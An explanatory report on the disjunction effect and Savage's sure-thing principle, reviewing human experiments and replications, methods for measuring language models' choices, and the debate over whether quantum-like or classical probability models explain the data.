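# The disjunction effect in language model choices, and whether quantum-like models explain it better than classical probability

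## The sure-thing principle and how a language model's choice is measured

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir described the disjunction effect in their 1992 paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. People who would accept an offer if they knew an event had happened, and would also accept it if they knew the event had not happened, sometimes turn it down when they don't know. Such choices break the sure-thing principle, a rule that the statistician Leonard J. Savage proposed as part of the theory of rational decision. Some researchers explain the effect with quantum-like models, which use the probability rules of quantum theory without supposing that anything in the chooser is physically quantum. Others explain it within ordinary probability theory. Large language models now make some decisions on people's behalf and stand in for people in simulated experiments,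 which raises the questions of whether their choices show the effect, whether the order of questions changes their answers, and whether quantum-like models explain those answers better than classical ones.

There is too little evidence to say whether language models show the disjunction effect. Few researchers have tested it directly, and two studies from 2026 report how closely models matched people, but do not fully report how often the models chose each option. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through twelve classic studies, including Shafir and Tversky's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. The models reproduced the strategic games less accurately than the social psychology studies. In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the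 same game. When the prompt described no person to imitate, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-flash both scored 0.694 out of 1 for agreement with the human results. A model that never cooperated in any version of the game would get exactly that score and would show no disjunction effect. Other mixtures of answers could produce the same score, but two different models would be unlikely to reach it by chance.

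Language models' answers change with the order in which a prompt lists the options. A separate test is needed to show whether they also change with the order of questions in the way quantum-like models predict. Quantum-like models can reproduce the human data on the disjunction effect, but so can classical ones, and the published tests on language models provide too little data to distinguish between the two.

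### The principle and its proviso

Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in 1954 with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy some property. The businessman considers the outcome of the next presidential election relevant to the purchase. He finds that he would buy if he were certain the Republican would win, and also if he were certain the Democrat would win. He concludes that he should buy now, without knowing who will win. Savage wrote that, apart from the assumption that preferences form a simple ordering, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance" (Savage, 1988, *The sure-thing principle*, a reprint of the passage).

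His more formal version concerns two acts, *f* and *g*, and an event *B*. First, if a person would not prefer *f* to *g* either on learning that *B* had happened or on learning that it had not, then they do not prefer *f* to *g*. Second, if they would definitely prefer *g* to *f* on learning that *B* had happened, and would not prefer *f* to *g* on learning that it had not, then they definitely prefer *g* to *f*. The second part applies only if the person does not regard *B* as virtually impossible, because a preference that holds only in a case that will never arise is no reason to favour *g* now.

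The principle looks like a truth of logic, but it is not one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who works on the mathematics of causation, traces in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016) what else it needs. Suppose that a person values an act by its expected value:

value of *f* = P(*B*) × (value of *f* if *B*) + P(not *B*) × (value of *f* if not *B*)

The value of *g* is a weighted average of the same form. If *f* is worth more than *g* in each case, then *f* has the higher average, provided that both averages use the same weights. The weights are the same only if *B* has the same probability whichever act the person chooses.

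The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how this reasoning can fail by changing one detail of Savage's story. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman thinks buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. In Pearl's version, he also thinks this candidate would be a disaster for the city. Suppose the property is worth 1 to him whoever wins, a Democratic mayor is worth −10 to him, and buying raises the Democrat's chance of winning from 40% to 60%. Once he knows the winner, buying is better by 1 in either case. Before the election, buying has an expected value of 1 − 6 = −5 and not buying has an expected value of −4, so he should not buy.

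Jeffrey proposed applying the principle only where "states are independent of acts". This rules out acts that influence the event or are only evidence about it. Pearl considers that too strict. People of a certain sex or education may seek a treatment more often than others, so the choice of treatment carries information about the person. But the treatment doesn't change their sex or education, so Pearl would still apply the principle. *The Sure Thing* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2021) likewise derives the principle, in causal settings, from coherent preferences and a condition of causal independence. For an experiment, Jeffrey's stricter condition is still safer. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence about the event can depart from the principle without being confused, and the experimenter could mistake that for a disjunction effect.

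The proviso also explains why the principle covers deliberate acts but not things one merely observes. Pearl notes that it is easy to construct data in which smokers succeed more often than non-smokers among men and among women, but less often when the two groups are combined, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The mathematician Colin Blyth turned such data into a betting game in which the player wins more often by violating the sure-thing principle. The game breaks the proviso because the player's choice of bet changes the chance that the person drawn has the relevant property.

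### Three versions of one question

To test the principle, an experimenter writes three versions of a decision problem that differ only in what the chooser knows about the event. In the first the chooser knows it has happened, in the second the chooser knows it has not, and in the third the chooser does not know either way. The first two are the known conditions and the third is the unknown condition.

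Tversky and Shafir's Hawaii problem, reproduced in *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* (2008), tests the sure-thing principle. A tired student has just taken a tough qualifying exam and sees a very cheap five-day Christmas package to Hawaii. The offer expires tomorrow. The student can buy the package, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the price available until the day after tomorrow. In one version the student has passed, in another the student has failed and must retake the exam after the holidays, and in the third the result is unknown. Under the principle, a student who would buy the package after passing, to celebrate, and after failing, to recover, should buy it without waiting for the result. Many of Tversky and Shafir's participants did not buy it when the result was unknown.

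In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the unknown event is the other player's move. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or compete without seeing the other's decision. With the payoffs that Deng and colleagues used, a player gets more by competing whatever the other does, receiving 85 instead of 75 if the other cooperates and 30 instead of 25 if the other competes. The disjunction effect occurs here when players compete if they know the other has cooperated, and also if they know the other has competed, but cooperate when they do not know what the other has done.

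The game is a less clean test of the principle than a gamble on a coin that has already landed. A player may reason that similar people tend to decide alike, and so take their own cooperation as a sign that the other player will cooperate too. This violates Jeffrey's proviso but not Pearl's. The concern is greater if a language model treats its opponent as a copy of itself.

Tversky and Shafir proposed that people have one reason to accept if the event happens and a different reason if it does not, but lack a clear reason while the outcome is unknown. They also found that people obey the principle once they know what they would prefer under each outcome. An experimenter who shows the three versions side by side may therefore remove the effect under study.

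Researchers usually compare results from the three conditions by means of the law of total probability. Take a set of cases that are exclusive (no two can be true together) and exhaustive (one of them must be true). The overall probability of *A* is then the average of its probabilities in the separate cases, weighted by how probable each case is. With one event and its opposite:

P(*A*) = P(*B*) × P(*A* given *B*) + P(not *B*) × P(*A* given not *B*)

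Suppose that *B* has a 25% chance of being true, and that people accept an offer 80% of the time if *B* is true and 60% of the time if it is not. The overall acceptance rate must then be 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65%. Whatever the chance of *B*, the overall rate must be between 60% and 80%, so a rate of 45% in the unknown condition would not fit the formula. *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory* (2008) treats failures of the sure-thing principle as failures to follow classical probability. *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* (2026) notes that others dispute that the three observed rates are the probabilities that belong in this formula.

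The disjunction effect concerns what people choose, whereas people commit the disjunction fallacy when they judge "A or B" to be less probable than A alone or B alone. *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018) distinguishes the two, but *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) uses the word "fallacy" for the choice effect, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one an author means.

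### How a language model produces a choice

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If an experimenter asks the model to answer "A" or "B", its choice is the letter drawn. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question.

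A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. If a model gives A 80% and B 20% at temperature 1, the odds for A are 4 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94% for A. At temperature 2 they fall to 2 to 1, or about 67%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

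Temperature often matters less in practice than these figures suggest. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a model that had to name a single best album gave its most common answer in 90% of replies at temperature 0.8 and 82% at temperature 2. Experimenters also cannot always change the temperature. One reasoning model in *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) accepted only its default value.

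Temperature 0 is a poor setting for testing the disjunction effect because it shows only the model's most probable answer. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, give the example of a model choosing between two brands of nappies after one cuts its price. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 in the probability of choosing that brand changes the top answer, but a rise from 0.01 to 0.49 does not. Similarly, a model that accepts an offer with probability 0.51 in both known conditions and 0.49 in the unknown one would show a perfect disjunction effect at temperature 0, even though the probabilities differ by only two percentage points. A drop from 0.99 to 0.51 would not show up at all.

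A model's choice also depends on the rest of the conversation, because the model computes its probabilities from all the preceding text, including earlier questions and its own answers. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked six models to make ten decisions in a row, choosing each of two options with probability one half, and showed them their previous choices. Five of the six switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, far more than the 50% expected of a fair coin. One of them, Gemma 4, chose each option exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences. Because answers given in sequence like this are not independent, Foster started a fresh conversation for every decision in his main experiments.

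*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks the model to treat a second scenario as "completely separate", but an instruction to ignore earlier text doesn't remove the first scenario from the context. This is a serious problem for measuring the disjunction effect, because Tversky and Shafir found that people tend to follow the sure-thing principle when they are aware of their preferences under each outcome. In one example from Deng and colleagues, a single reply answers all three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. This design can show whether a model is consistent when it sees the three versions together, which is an easier test than the one people fail.

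Finally, the model may answer at once or reason first. In Foster's experiments, a model with reasoning off answers with a single token. With reasoning on, it first writes many tokens of working, and its final choice depends on what they contain. Reasoning can make the choice almost certain. Foster told models to pick one option with a stated probability, such as one third, and the other with the remainder. Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, picked the less likely option 1,450 times when it answered at once and 46 times in 3,840 replies when it reasoned. Reasoning also lets a model work through "if the other cooperates" and "if the other competes" in turn, the step that Tversky and Shafir think people leave out. Because of these differences, results from the two modes should not go into one average.

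### What a choice rate means

A model's choice rate is the share of its replies that pick a given option when an experimenter asks the same question many times. It estimates the probability that the model picks that option, which Sun and Zhang define as the rate over endless repetitions of the same prompt with the same settings. For a rate near one half, Foster puts the margin of error at about 9 percentage points with 120 replies and 4.5 with 480, so a test with a few dozen replies per condition could miss a moderate disjunction effect or show one by chance. Where token probabilities are available, an experimenter can average them instead of counting replies. Sun and Zhang prove that this average converges to the same probability at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, and in their experiment it needed up to 20 times less computation.

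Human choice rates can reflect differences between people. If 60% of students buy the holiday, six in ten may be sure to buy and the rest sure not to. If a model buys in 60% of replies to one fixed prompt, the variation comes from the random draw within a single system. Some researchers try to imitate a population by asking the model to play a different person in each run. Liu and colleagues compared a blank prompt with prompts that supplied either an age, gender and education or a whole life story. The rate then reflects both the random draw and the differences between the descriptions.

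Averages over different wordings can also mislead. Foster had models play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice, and he varied which option came first in the prompt. When the payoffs gave no reason to favour either option, Gemma 4 picked the first one listed in all 1,440 replies. Its average over the two orders was therefore exactly one half, which could be mistaken for indifference. Labels can matter as much. When Nemotron answered at once, it chose an option 48 percentage points more often if its label was Z than if it was W. A gap of that size could hide a disjunction effect or be mistaken for one, so researchers need to use the same labels and the same balance of orders in all three conditions, and to report the rates for each wording separately.

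A language model may also put nearly all its probability on one answer, which is called saturation. If it accepts in every reply under all three conditions, its answers are consistent with the sure-thing principle on that question. But because the answers don't vary, quantum-like and classical models can fit them equally well.

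## The human experiments and their replications

Tversky and Shafir reported the disjunction effect in a gamble, a holiday purchase and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A large online study replicated the holiday result. One later experiment found a strong effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and two others found a weak one. The gamble is the cleanest test of the sure-thing principle, but most attempts to replicate its result have failed. In the largest of these attempts, the outcome depended on which version of the question people saw first.

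### The original experiments

For the gamble, Tversky and Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just played a game with a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100. The students said whether they would make the same bet again if they had won, if they had lost, and if they did not yet know the result. No real money was at stake. *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks* reprints the wording.

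Tversky and Shafir had 98 students answer all three versions. *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, 2020) reports that the students saw the winning version first, the losing version 7 days later and the unknown version 10 days after that. The second bet was accepted by 69% after a win, 59% after a loss and 36% when they did not know the outcome. Tversky and Shafir also gave each version to a separate group of 71 people, and the acceptance rates were 69%, 57% and 38%. Because each of these people saw only one version, the drop can't have come from putting the unknown version last.

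Far fewer students showed the full reversal than the averages might suggest. Of the 98 students, 26 accepted the bet after a win and after a loss but refused it when they didn't know the outcome, while 14 accepted in all three cases. So of the 40 who accepted after both outcomes, 65% refused when they didn't know the outcome. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*, also count 4 students who refused after both outcomes but accepted when they didn't know, which brings the number who broke the principle to 30. Nearly half of the students accepted after one outcome and refused after the other, and the principle allows them either choice when they don't know the outcome.

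The holiday problem produced a similar drop. *Classical Logical versus Quantum Conceptual Thought* reports that 54% of students bought the trip to Hawaii when they had passed the exam and 57% when they had failed, but only 32% bought it when they did not know the result. Different students answered each version, so the data don't show how many individuals would have reversed their choice.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results come from Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty*, also from 1992. Students played a series of single games, each supposedly against a new opponent. In some games they learned that they had been randomly placed in a "bonus group", whose members found out the opponent's move before choosing their own. They competed 97% of the time when they knew the opponent had competed and 84% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, but only 63% when they didn't know the opponent's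 move. *A Quantum Information Processing Explanation of Disjunction Effects* (Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang, 2006) reports these figures and says that a computer made the opponents' moves.

### Reasons for choosing

Tversky and Shafir's explanation, that people lack a clear reason to accept while the outcome is unknown, fits the gamble as well as the holiday. Someone who has won the first bet can afford to play again with the winnings, and someone who has lost can play again to recover the money. A person who doesn't know the outcome doesn't know which reason applies. Tversky and Shafir, with Itamar Simonson, later developed this idea in *Reason-based choice* (1993) into a wider theory of choice that also covers conflict between options and the influence of context.

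If this is right, the effect should be strongest when people would have different reasons for their choice after each outcome. A student who wants to go to Hawaii simply because the trip is cheap has the same reason whether they pass or fail, and still has it when they don't know the result.

The account also assumes that people don't consider each outcome in turn, since anyone who did would notice that they would make the same choice under each. Shafir and Tversky call this failure nonconsequential reasoning, and they saw it in other puzzles too, including Newcomb's problem, in which a player must choose between boxes that a very accurate predictor has already filled. They also found that people obey the principle once they see their own preferences under each outcome, which supports this part of the account.

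Tversky and Shafir also gave a more exact explanation for the gamble, using prospect theory. In this theory, which Tversky had developed with Daniel Kahneman, people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. As an example, with simple numbers in place of theirs, suppose that a gain is worth its square root and a loss is worth minus twice the square root of its size.

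- After a win, stopping leaves the player $200 up, which is worth about 14.1. Playing again leads to $400 up or $100 up, worth 15 on average, so the player accepts.
- After a loss, stopping leaves the player $100 down, worth −20. Playing again leads to $100 up or $200 down, worth about −9.1 on average, so the player accepts.
- If the outcome is unknown, the player ignores the first bet and starts from zero. Stopping is worth 0, and playing is worth about −2.9, so the player refuses.

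Prospect theory explains the refusal of the second bet only if players ignore the first bet when they don't know its outcome. A player who averaged over a possible win and a possible loss would accept the second bet, since accepting is better in both cases. The theory therefore explains why a bet that looks good after a win or a loss can look bad from a starting point of zero, but not why people would start from zero.

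Broekaert and colleagues show that this version predicts more acceptances as the stakes rise, whereas their participants accepted less often at higher stakes. Some of their participants also accepted more often in the unknown condition than in either known one, which the theory does not allow.

### Rival explanations

The $5 option makes the holiday problem harder to interpret than the gamble. Students who knew their exam result could pay $5 for an extra day to decide, while those who didn't know it would also learn it before deciding. Paying makes sense for someone who would go to Hawaii only after passing or only after failing, and is a waste only for someone who would go either way. Because different students answered each version, the purchase rates don't show how many would have gone either way.

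Students may also be unsure how they will feel once they know the result. Paying $5 protects them against buying a holiday they no longer want. This is sensible for someone who has to guess their later preference, though it doesn't quite justify paying if that preference really is the same after either result. A gambler in the other task can only accept or refuse, and so can't pay a small fee for information before deciding.

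For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shafir and Tversky suggested an explanation they called quasi-magical thinking, based on the idea that similar people tend to decide alike. Mutual cooperation pays more than mutual competition, so a player who doesn't know the opponent's move cooperates, as if this would make the opponent cooperate too. Once the move is known, there is nothing left to influence and the player competes. This explanation applies only where the unknown event is someone else's decision, so it can't account for a gambler who refuses a second bet on a coin.

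A simpler explanation is that players are confused and guess more often when they don't know the opponent's move. Guessing would pull the competition rate towards 50%, which could explain the 63% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Busemeyer and colleagues reject this explanation because guessing could not have lowered acceptance of the gamble to 36%. Their objection is good if the two tasks share a cause, but it depends on a drop that later gamble experiments mostly failed to reproduce.

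The wording may also matter, because people who read that they don't know the outcome of a bet may not think of it as "I have either won $200 or lost $100", which is how the sure-thing principle treats it. Because of this concern, Broekaert and colleagues stated both possible amounts in the version where the outcome was unknown.

### The gamble in later experiments

Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001), in *The Disjunction Effect*, tested the gamble in four experiments and found no significant effect. Shan (2022), in *Brainwave Phase Stability*, lists the acceptance rates. When separate groups considered the original stakes, converted into Austrian schillings, 60% accepted after a win, 47% after a loss and 47% when they did not know the outcome. With lower stakes, the rates were 83%, 70% and 62%. Acceptance was lowest when the outcome was unknown, as the disjunction effect predicts, but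 the difference was not statistically significant. When the same 35 people answered all three versions, the rates were 80%, 37% and 43%.

In the fourth experiment, Kuhberger and colleagues led students to believe that they were risking their own money, then cancelled their debts at the end. The students accepted at rates of 68%, 32% and 38%, so the effect did not return even though they thought the stakes were real. Broekaert and colleagues point out that people who agree to risk their own money may be unusually fond of risk, so the result may not apply to everyone else.

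Lambdin and Burdsal took a more favourable view of the effect in 2007. They gave 55 people all three versions in random order and got acceptance rates of 64%, 47% and 38%. They argued that a test of the principle should look only at people who accept in both known conditions, not at average rates. About 42% of those people refused in the unknown condition. The figure was 65% in Tversky and Shafir's experiment, but about 24% in Kuhberger and colleagues' experiment with 35 people, and below 20% in each of the comparable experiments by Broekaert and colleagues.

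Broekaert and colleagues object to counting people this way. They treat each answer as partly random, so someone with a 70% tendency to accept will refuse three times in ten. Such a person can produce the full reversal by chance, without any settled preference that violates the principle.

If the 98 students' answers to the three versions had been unrelated, the expected share of full reversals would have been 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64, or 26%, and the actual share was 27%. The other combinations of answers also occurred about as often as expected. The 26 reversals therefore add little to what the averages already show, although the fall in the average to 36% still needs an explanation. The table gives the same comparison for later experiments in which each person saw all three versions. The figures for Broekaert and colleagues are for stakes of $200 and $100.

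| Experiment | People | Accept after a win | Accept after a loss | Accept when unknown | Full reversals | Expected if answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 27% | 26% |
| Kuhberger and colleagues | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% | 16% | 19% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | 5% | 12% |
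| Broekaert and colleagues, known versions first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | 8% | 14% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown version first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | 7% | 11% |

In every later experiment, full reversals were rarer than they would be if each person's answers were unrelated. One likely reason is that Tversky and Shafir's students answered the versions days apart, whereas later participants saw them together or within a few minutes and could more easily keep their answers consistent. This fits Tversky and Shafir's view that people follow the sure-thing principle when they are aware of their own preferences. But timing can't explain why the experiments with separate groups also failed to reproduce the effect, because nobody in those groups had an earlier answer to be consistent with.

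Broekaert and colleagues also found that their participants were more willing to bet after a loss than after a win, which nobody had reported from the earlier gambles. They recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and every gamble was imaginary. Whatever reasons influenced Tversky and Shafir's students may have influenced these participants less.

Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021) made the closest attempt to repeat the original studies. They recruited 890 people, also through Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned each person to see either one version of a problem or all versions. Their results for the gamble did not match the original finding.

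Shan's table includes one later experiment, apparently by Surov and colleagues in 2019, in which the unknown rate did fall below both known rates. Acceptance was low throughout, at 30% after a win, 24% after a loss and 17% when the outcome was unknown. The drop from the loss rate to the unknown rate was 7 percentage points, which is small compared with the 23 points in Tversky and Shafir's main experiment.

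Culture could explain some of these differences. In *New Empirical Evidence on Disjunction Effect and Cultural Dependence* (2017), Mukhopadhyay, Nagaraj and Roy tossed a real coin for 101 engineering students in Bengaluru. They told 70 of them the result and kept it from the other 31. Of the students who knew they had won, 76% agreed to a second bet, compared with 58% of those who knew they had lost and 55% of those who did not know the result. The second bet had twice the stakes of the first, so the task differed slightly from Tversky and Shafir's.

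Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on culture and gender. Among women, the acceptance rate was 41% in the unknown condition, below the 75% and 53% in the known ones. Among men, it was 71%, between their known rates of 78% and 63%. But only 17 women and 14 men were in the unknown condition. The statistical tests also compare each rate with 50%, when they should compare the unknown rate with the known ones. For the whole sample, one more acceptance in the unknown condition would have closed almost all of the gap between its 55% rate and the lower known rate of 58%. The experiment is too small to establish or rule out a cultural difference.

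### The holiday problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma in later experiments

The holiday problem replicated better. Ziano and colleagues, who call it the "paying to know" problem, found a pattern consistent with the original. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the version of the question makes no difference to people's answers and 1 when it fully determines them. The value was 0.22 in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* and 0.30 in the replication, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.37.

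The same large study reproduced the effect in the task with an option to wait but not in the task without one, which makes it harder to treat the two as a single phenomenon. The holiday result is solid evidence that people put off a purchase, and will pay to do so, when they are about to learn something that feels relevant, but it is weaker evidence that they would turn down an option they would want whatever they learned.

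Replications of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment have had mixed results. Busemeyer and colleagues knew of two earlier replications and describe both as less convincing than the original. In an experiment by Li and Taplin (2002), players competed 83% of the time when they knew the opponent had competed, 66% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 60% when they did not know. Shan also lists rates for individual versions of the game, probably from the same experiment. In one version, players competed 80% and 77% of the time when they knew the opponent's move and 63% when they did not. In another, the unknown rate of 80% fell between the known rates of 77% and 83%. The effect may therefore depend on the payoffs, although Shan's rates are too high to average to those that Busemeyer and colleagues give for Li and Taplin.

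The other replication, by Croson (1999), had real people play each other. They competed 67% and 32% of the time in the two known conditions and 30% of the time in the unknown condition, only 2 points below the lower known rate. At most 32% of the players can have competed in both known conditions, so the sure-thing principle did not require most of them to compete in the unknown condition. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens add that Croson asked players to guess the opponent's move instead of revealing it, which makes this a different test.

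Busemeyer and colleagues then ran an experiment with 88 students at Indiana University. The students knew that they were playing against computer programs, and could earn between $5 and $20 depending on their decisions. Each played 40 games, including 18 Prisoner's Dilemmas, which used six sets of payoffs, each shown once in every condition. In these, the students competed 91% of the time when they knew the program had competed, 84% when they knew it had cooperated, and 66% when they did not know. The unknown rate was significantly lower than each of the known rates, and all three were close to Shafir and Tversky's 97%, 84% and 63%.

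This result makes kindness an unlikely explanation, since a program gains nothing when a player cooperates with it. The result doesn't rule out quasi-magical thinking. Busemeyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people respond to computers much as they do to other people, so the students may have expected the program to reason as they did. The researchers analysed only the average rates and didn't report how many players reversed their choice, though they could have counted this from their 528 complete sets of three answers.

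The order of the games was another weakness in their design. The students saw each set of payoffs first with the program's move unknown, and later in the two known versions. If they competed more as they gained experience, they would have competed less often when the move was unknown than when it was known, even without a disjunction effect. The filler games and the mixing of different payoffs would have reduced this problem but not removed it.

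### The order of the conditions

Broekaert and colleagues tested the effect of order in the larger of their two experiments. They collected complete answers from 1,119 people and analysed the 822 who passed hidden attention checks. Each person saw the gamble at five different stakes, from winning $50 or losing $25 up to winning $400 or losing $200. About half the participants answered all the known versions before the unknown ones, and the rest did the reverse.

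The result depended on which versions people answered first. Those who answered the unknown versions first accepted more often in the unknown condition than in either known condition at every level of the stakes, which is the opposite of the disjunction effect. Among those who answered the known versions first, the acceptance rate in the unknown condition was between the two known rates.

Most of the change came from more risk-averse people. Each participant also considered ten plain gambles with no earlier round, and Broekaert and colleagues classed the 429 who refused at least one of these as more risk-averse. When these people saw the known versions first, their acceptance rate was lower in the unknown condition than in either known condition, as Tversky and Shafir would have predicted. The evidence for this drop is borderline, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.062 under two methods of handling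 tied scores. When they saw the unknown versions first, their acceptance rate was higher in the unknown condition than in either known condition, and the evidence for this rise is strong (p ≤ 0.0002). Neither effect was significant among the 393 people who accepted all ten plain gambles.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people obey the principle once they are aware of their preferences. People who have just answered the known versions ought to be the most aware of what they would do, yet the disjunction effect showed any sign of appearing only when those versions came first. Broekaert and colleagues suggest that a state of mind from one block of questions carries over into the next. They did not measure that state directly, and they varied the stakes as well as the conditions, so their participants were not just answering the same problem three times.

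The same pattern also doesn't hold across tasks. Busemeyer and colleagues always showed the unknown version of a game first and found a large drop in competition, whereas the gamble results would suggest a rise. Their experiment had no group with the opposite order, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the order.

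## Which results count as a violation

Most of the experiments described so far compare how many people accept an offer in each condition. If fewer accept in the unknown condition than in either known condition, researchers usually report a disjunction effect. But the sure-thing principle is a rule about one person's preferences, and a group's acceptance rate can drop this way even if everyone in the group follows the rule. Of Tversky and Shafir's three original results, only the averages from the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot be explained unless some people violated the principle. For a language model that gives many answers to one prompt, the right test depends on why its answers vary.

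### Individuals and populations

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens point out that "disjunction effect" refers to two different effects, neither of which implies the other. In the individual effect, a person would make the same choice after either outcome but makes the opposite choice when the outcome is unknown. In the population effect, the share of people who accept is lower in the unknown condition than in either known condition.

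The main example is a population with two types of gambler. Half would bet again only after a win, and half only after a loss. Neither type bets again when the outcome is unknown.

| | Accept after a win | Accept after a loss | Accept when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Second half | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Whole population | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The drop from 50% to 0% is as large as it could be, yet everyone's choices make sense. Suppose that for someone in the first half, betting again is worth 1 more than stopping if they won and 3 less if they lost. If a win and a loss are equally likely, betting is worth 1 less than stopping on average, so this person refuses when the outcome is unknown. The same calculation applies to the second half with the outcomes swapped. Nobody violates the sure-thing principle, because it applies only to people who would make the same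 choice after both outcomes.

An aggregate acceptance rate can also fail to show individual violations. Suppose half of a population accepts after either outcome but refuses when the outcome is unknown, and the other half does the reverse. Everyone violates the sure-thing principle, but the acceptance rate is 50% in all three conditions.

Tversky and Shafir's 98 students differed from the two types of gambler. Broekaert and colleagues list how many students gave each combination of answers, which shows where the drop came from. Acceptance was 23 percentage points lower in the unknown condition than after a loss. The 26 students who accepted after both outcomes but refused when they didn't know the outcome, minus the 4 who did the reverse, account for about 22 of those points. Students whose choice depended on the outcome account for only about 1 point, though they account for about 11 points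 of the 33-point gap between the win and unknown conditions.

If answers are partly random, as Broekaert and colleagues think, this calculation shows which answers produced the drop, but not how many students would give the same answers if asked again.

### The argument from the law of total probability

Many researchers think the population effect matters even if it doesn't prove that any individual broke the principle, because they believe it violates the law of total probability. In *Quantum Cognition*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2022) argue that because the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma must either cooperate or compete, the cooperation rate when the opponent's move is unknown should be a weighted average of the rates when it is known. Shafir and Tversky's players cooperated 16% of the time when they knew the opponent had cooperated, 3% when they knew the opponent had competed, and 37% when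 they did not know. No weighted average of 16% and 3% equals 37%. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens list thirteen publications that claim such a violation, and say the claim has been a main argument for quantum-like models.

They reply that the three figures do not belong in the same formula, because the standard argument takes the overall rate from people who don't know their result and the conditional rates from people who do. The two-type population satisfies the law of total probability in each case taken separately. If a coin is tossed for each person and nobody learns the result, none of the winners and none of the losers bet again, so the overall rate is 0%. If everyone learns their result, half of the winners and half of the losers bet again, so the overall rate is 50%.

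In probability theory, conditioning on a win means looking only at the people who won, without changing anything about them. Telling people that they won can change what they do, so it creates a new probability distribution. The law of total probability holds within each distribution but does not connect one with the other. Connecting them requires assuming that the same share of people bet whether or not they know the result. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens see no reason to assume this, since a person can sensibly change a decision after learning something relevant.

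*More Causes Less Effect* seems to strengthen the standard argument by arguing that the law of total probability fails even if the event has a different probability in the unknown condition. The arithmetic is right, since no weighted average of 16% and 3% can equal 37%. But Gelastopoulos and Le Mens object to the conditional rates, not the weights, so this argument does not answer them.

*Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability* offers a more serious reply, distinguishing two meanings of "the opponent competes". If the phrase refers to what the opponent actually does, Gelastopoulos and Le Mens are right, but the law then doesn't constrain how people decide. Players who don't know the opponent's move cannot respond to it, so they compete equally often whichever move the opponent has made, and the formula holds whatever the data. If the phrase refers to what the player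 expects, the law does constrain the player's thinking.

Even then, the data conflict with the law only under a further assumption. The standard argument takes the rate among players who know that the opponent competed and applies it to players who only expect it. This treats every player in the unknown condition as certain of one move or the other. The paper drops that assumption and uses a classical model in which players can be unsure. Its reply therefore limits the objection to one meaning of the event, but does not show that the data violate the law.

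Gelastopoulos and Le Mens make an exception for experiments such as Croson's, in which players guess the opponent's move instead of learning it. A guess gives the player no new information about the opponent. If players choose differently just because they were asked to guess, the difference can't be explained by their having learned something relevant.

Some researchers who use quantum-like models are also cautious about the standard claim. Broekaert and colleagues write that "violation of the law" in their paper means violation of a prediction derived from the law. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) notes that a classical model can produce the population effect if learning the outcome changes a person's state in some way other than ordinary Bayesian updating. The population effect alone is therefore no reason to abandon classical probability, although quantum-like models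 may still describe the data well.

### The disjunction law

Averages can sometimes prove that people violated the sure-thing principle, even when each person answered only one version. Suppose 90% of a population would accept after a win and 80% after a loss. Then at most 30% (10% plus 20%) would refuse after at least one outcome, so at least 70% would accept after both. The principle requires all of those people to accept when the outcome is unknown, so if fewer than 70% of the population accepts, someone has violated it.

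The same reasoning gives an upper limit. Anyone who would refuse after both outcomes must refuse when the outcome is unknown, so only people who would accept after at least one outcome can accept. Their share cannot be larger than the two known rates added together. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens call the result the disjunction law. If *W*, *L* and *U* are the acceptance rates after a win, after a loss and when the outcome is unknown, then:

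*W* + *L* − 1 ≤ *U* ≤ *W* + *L*

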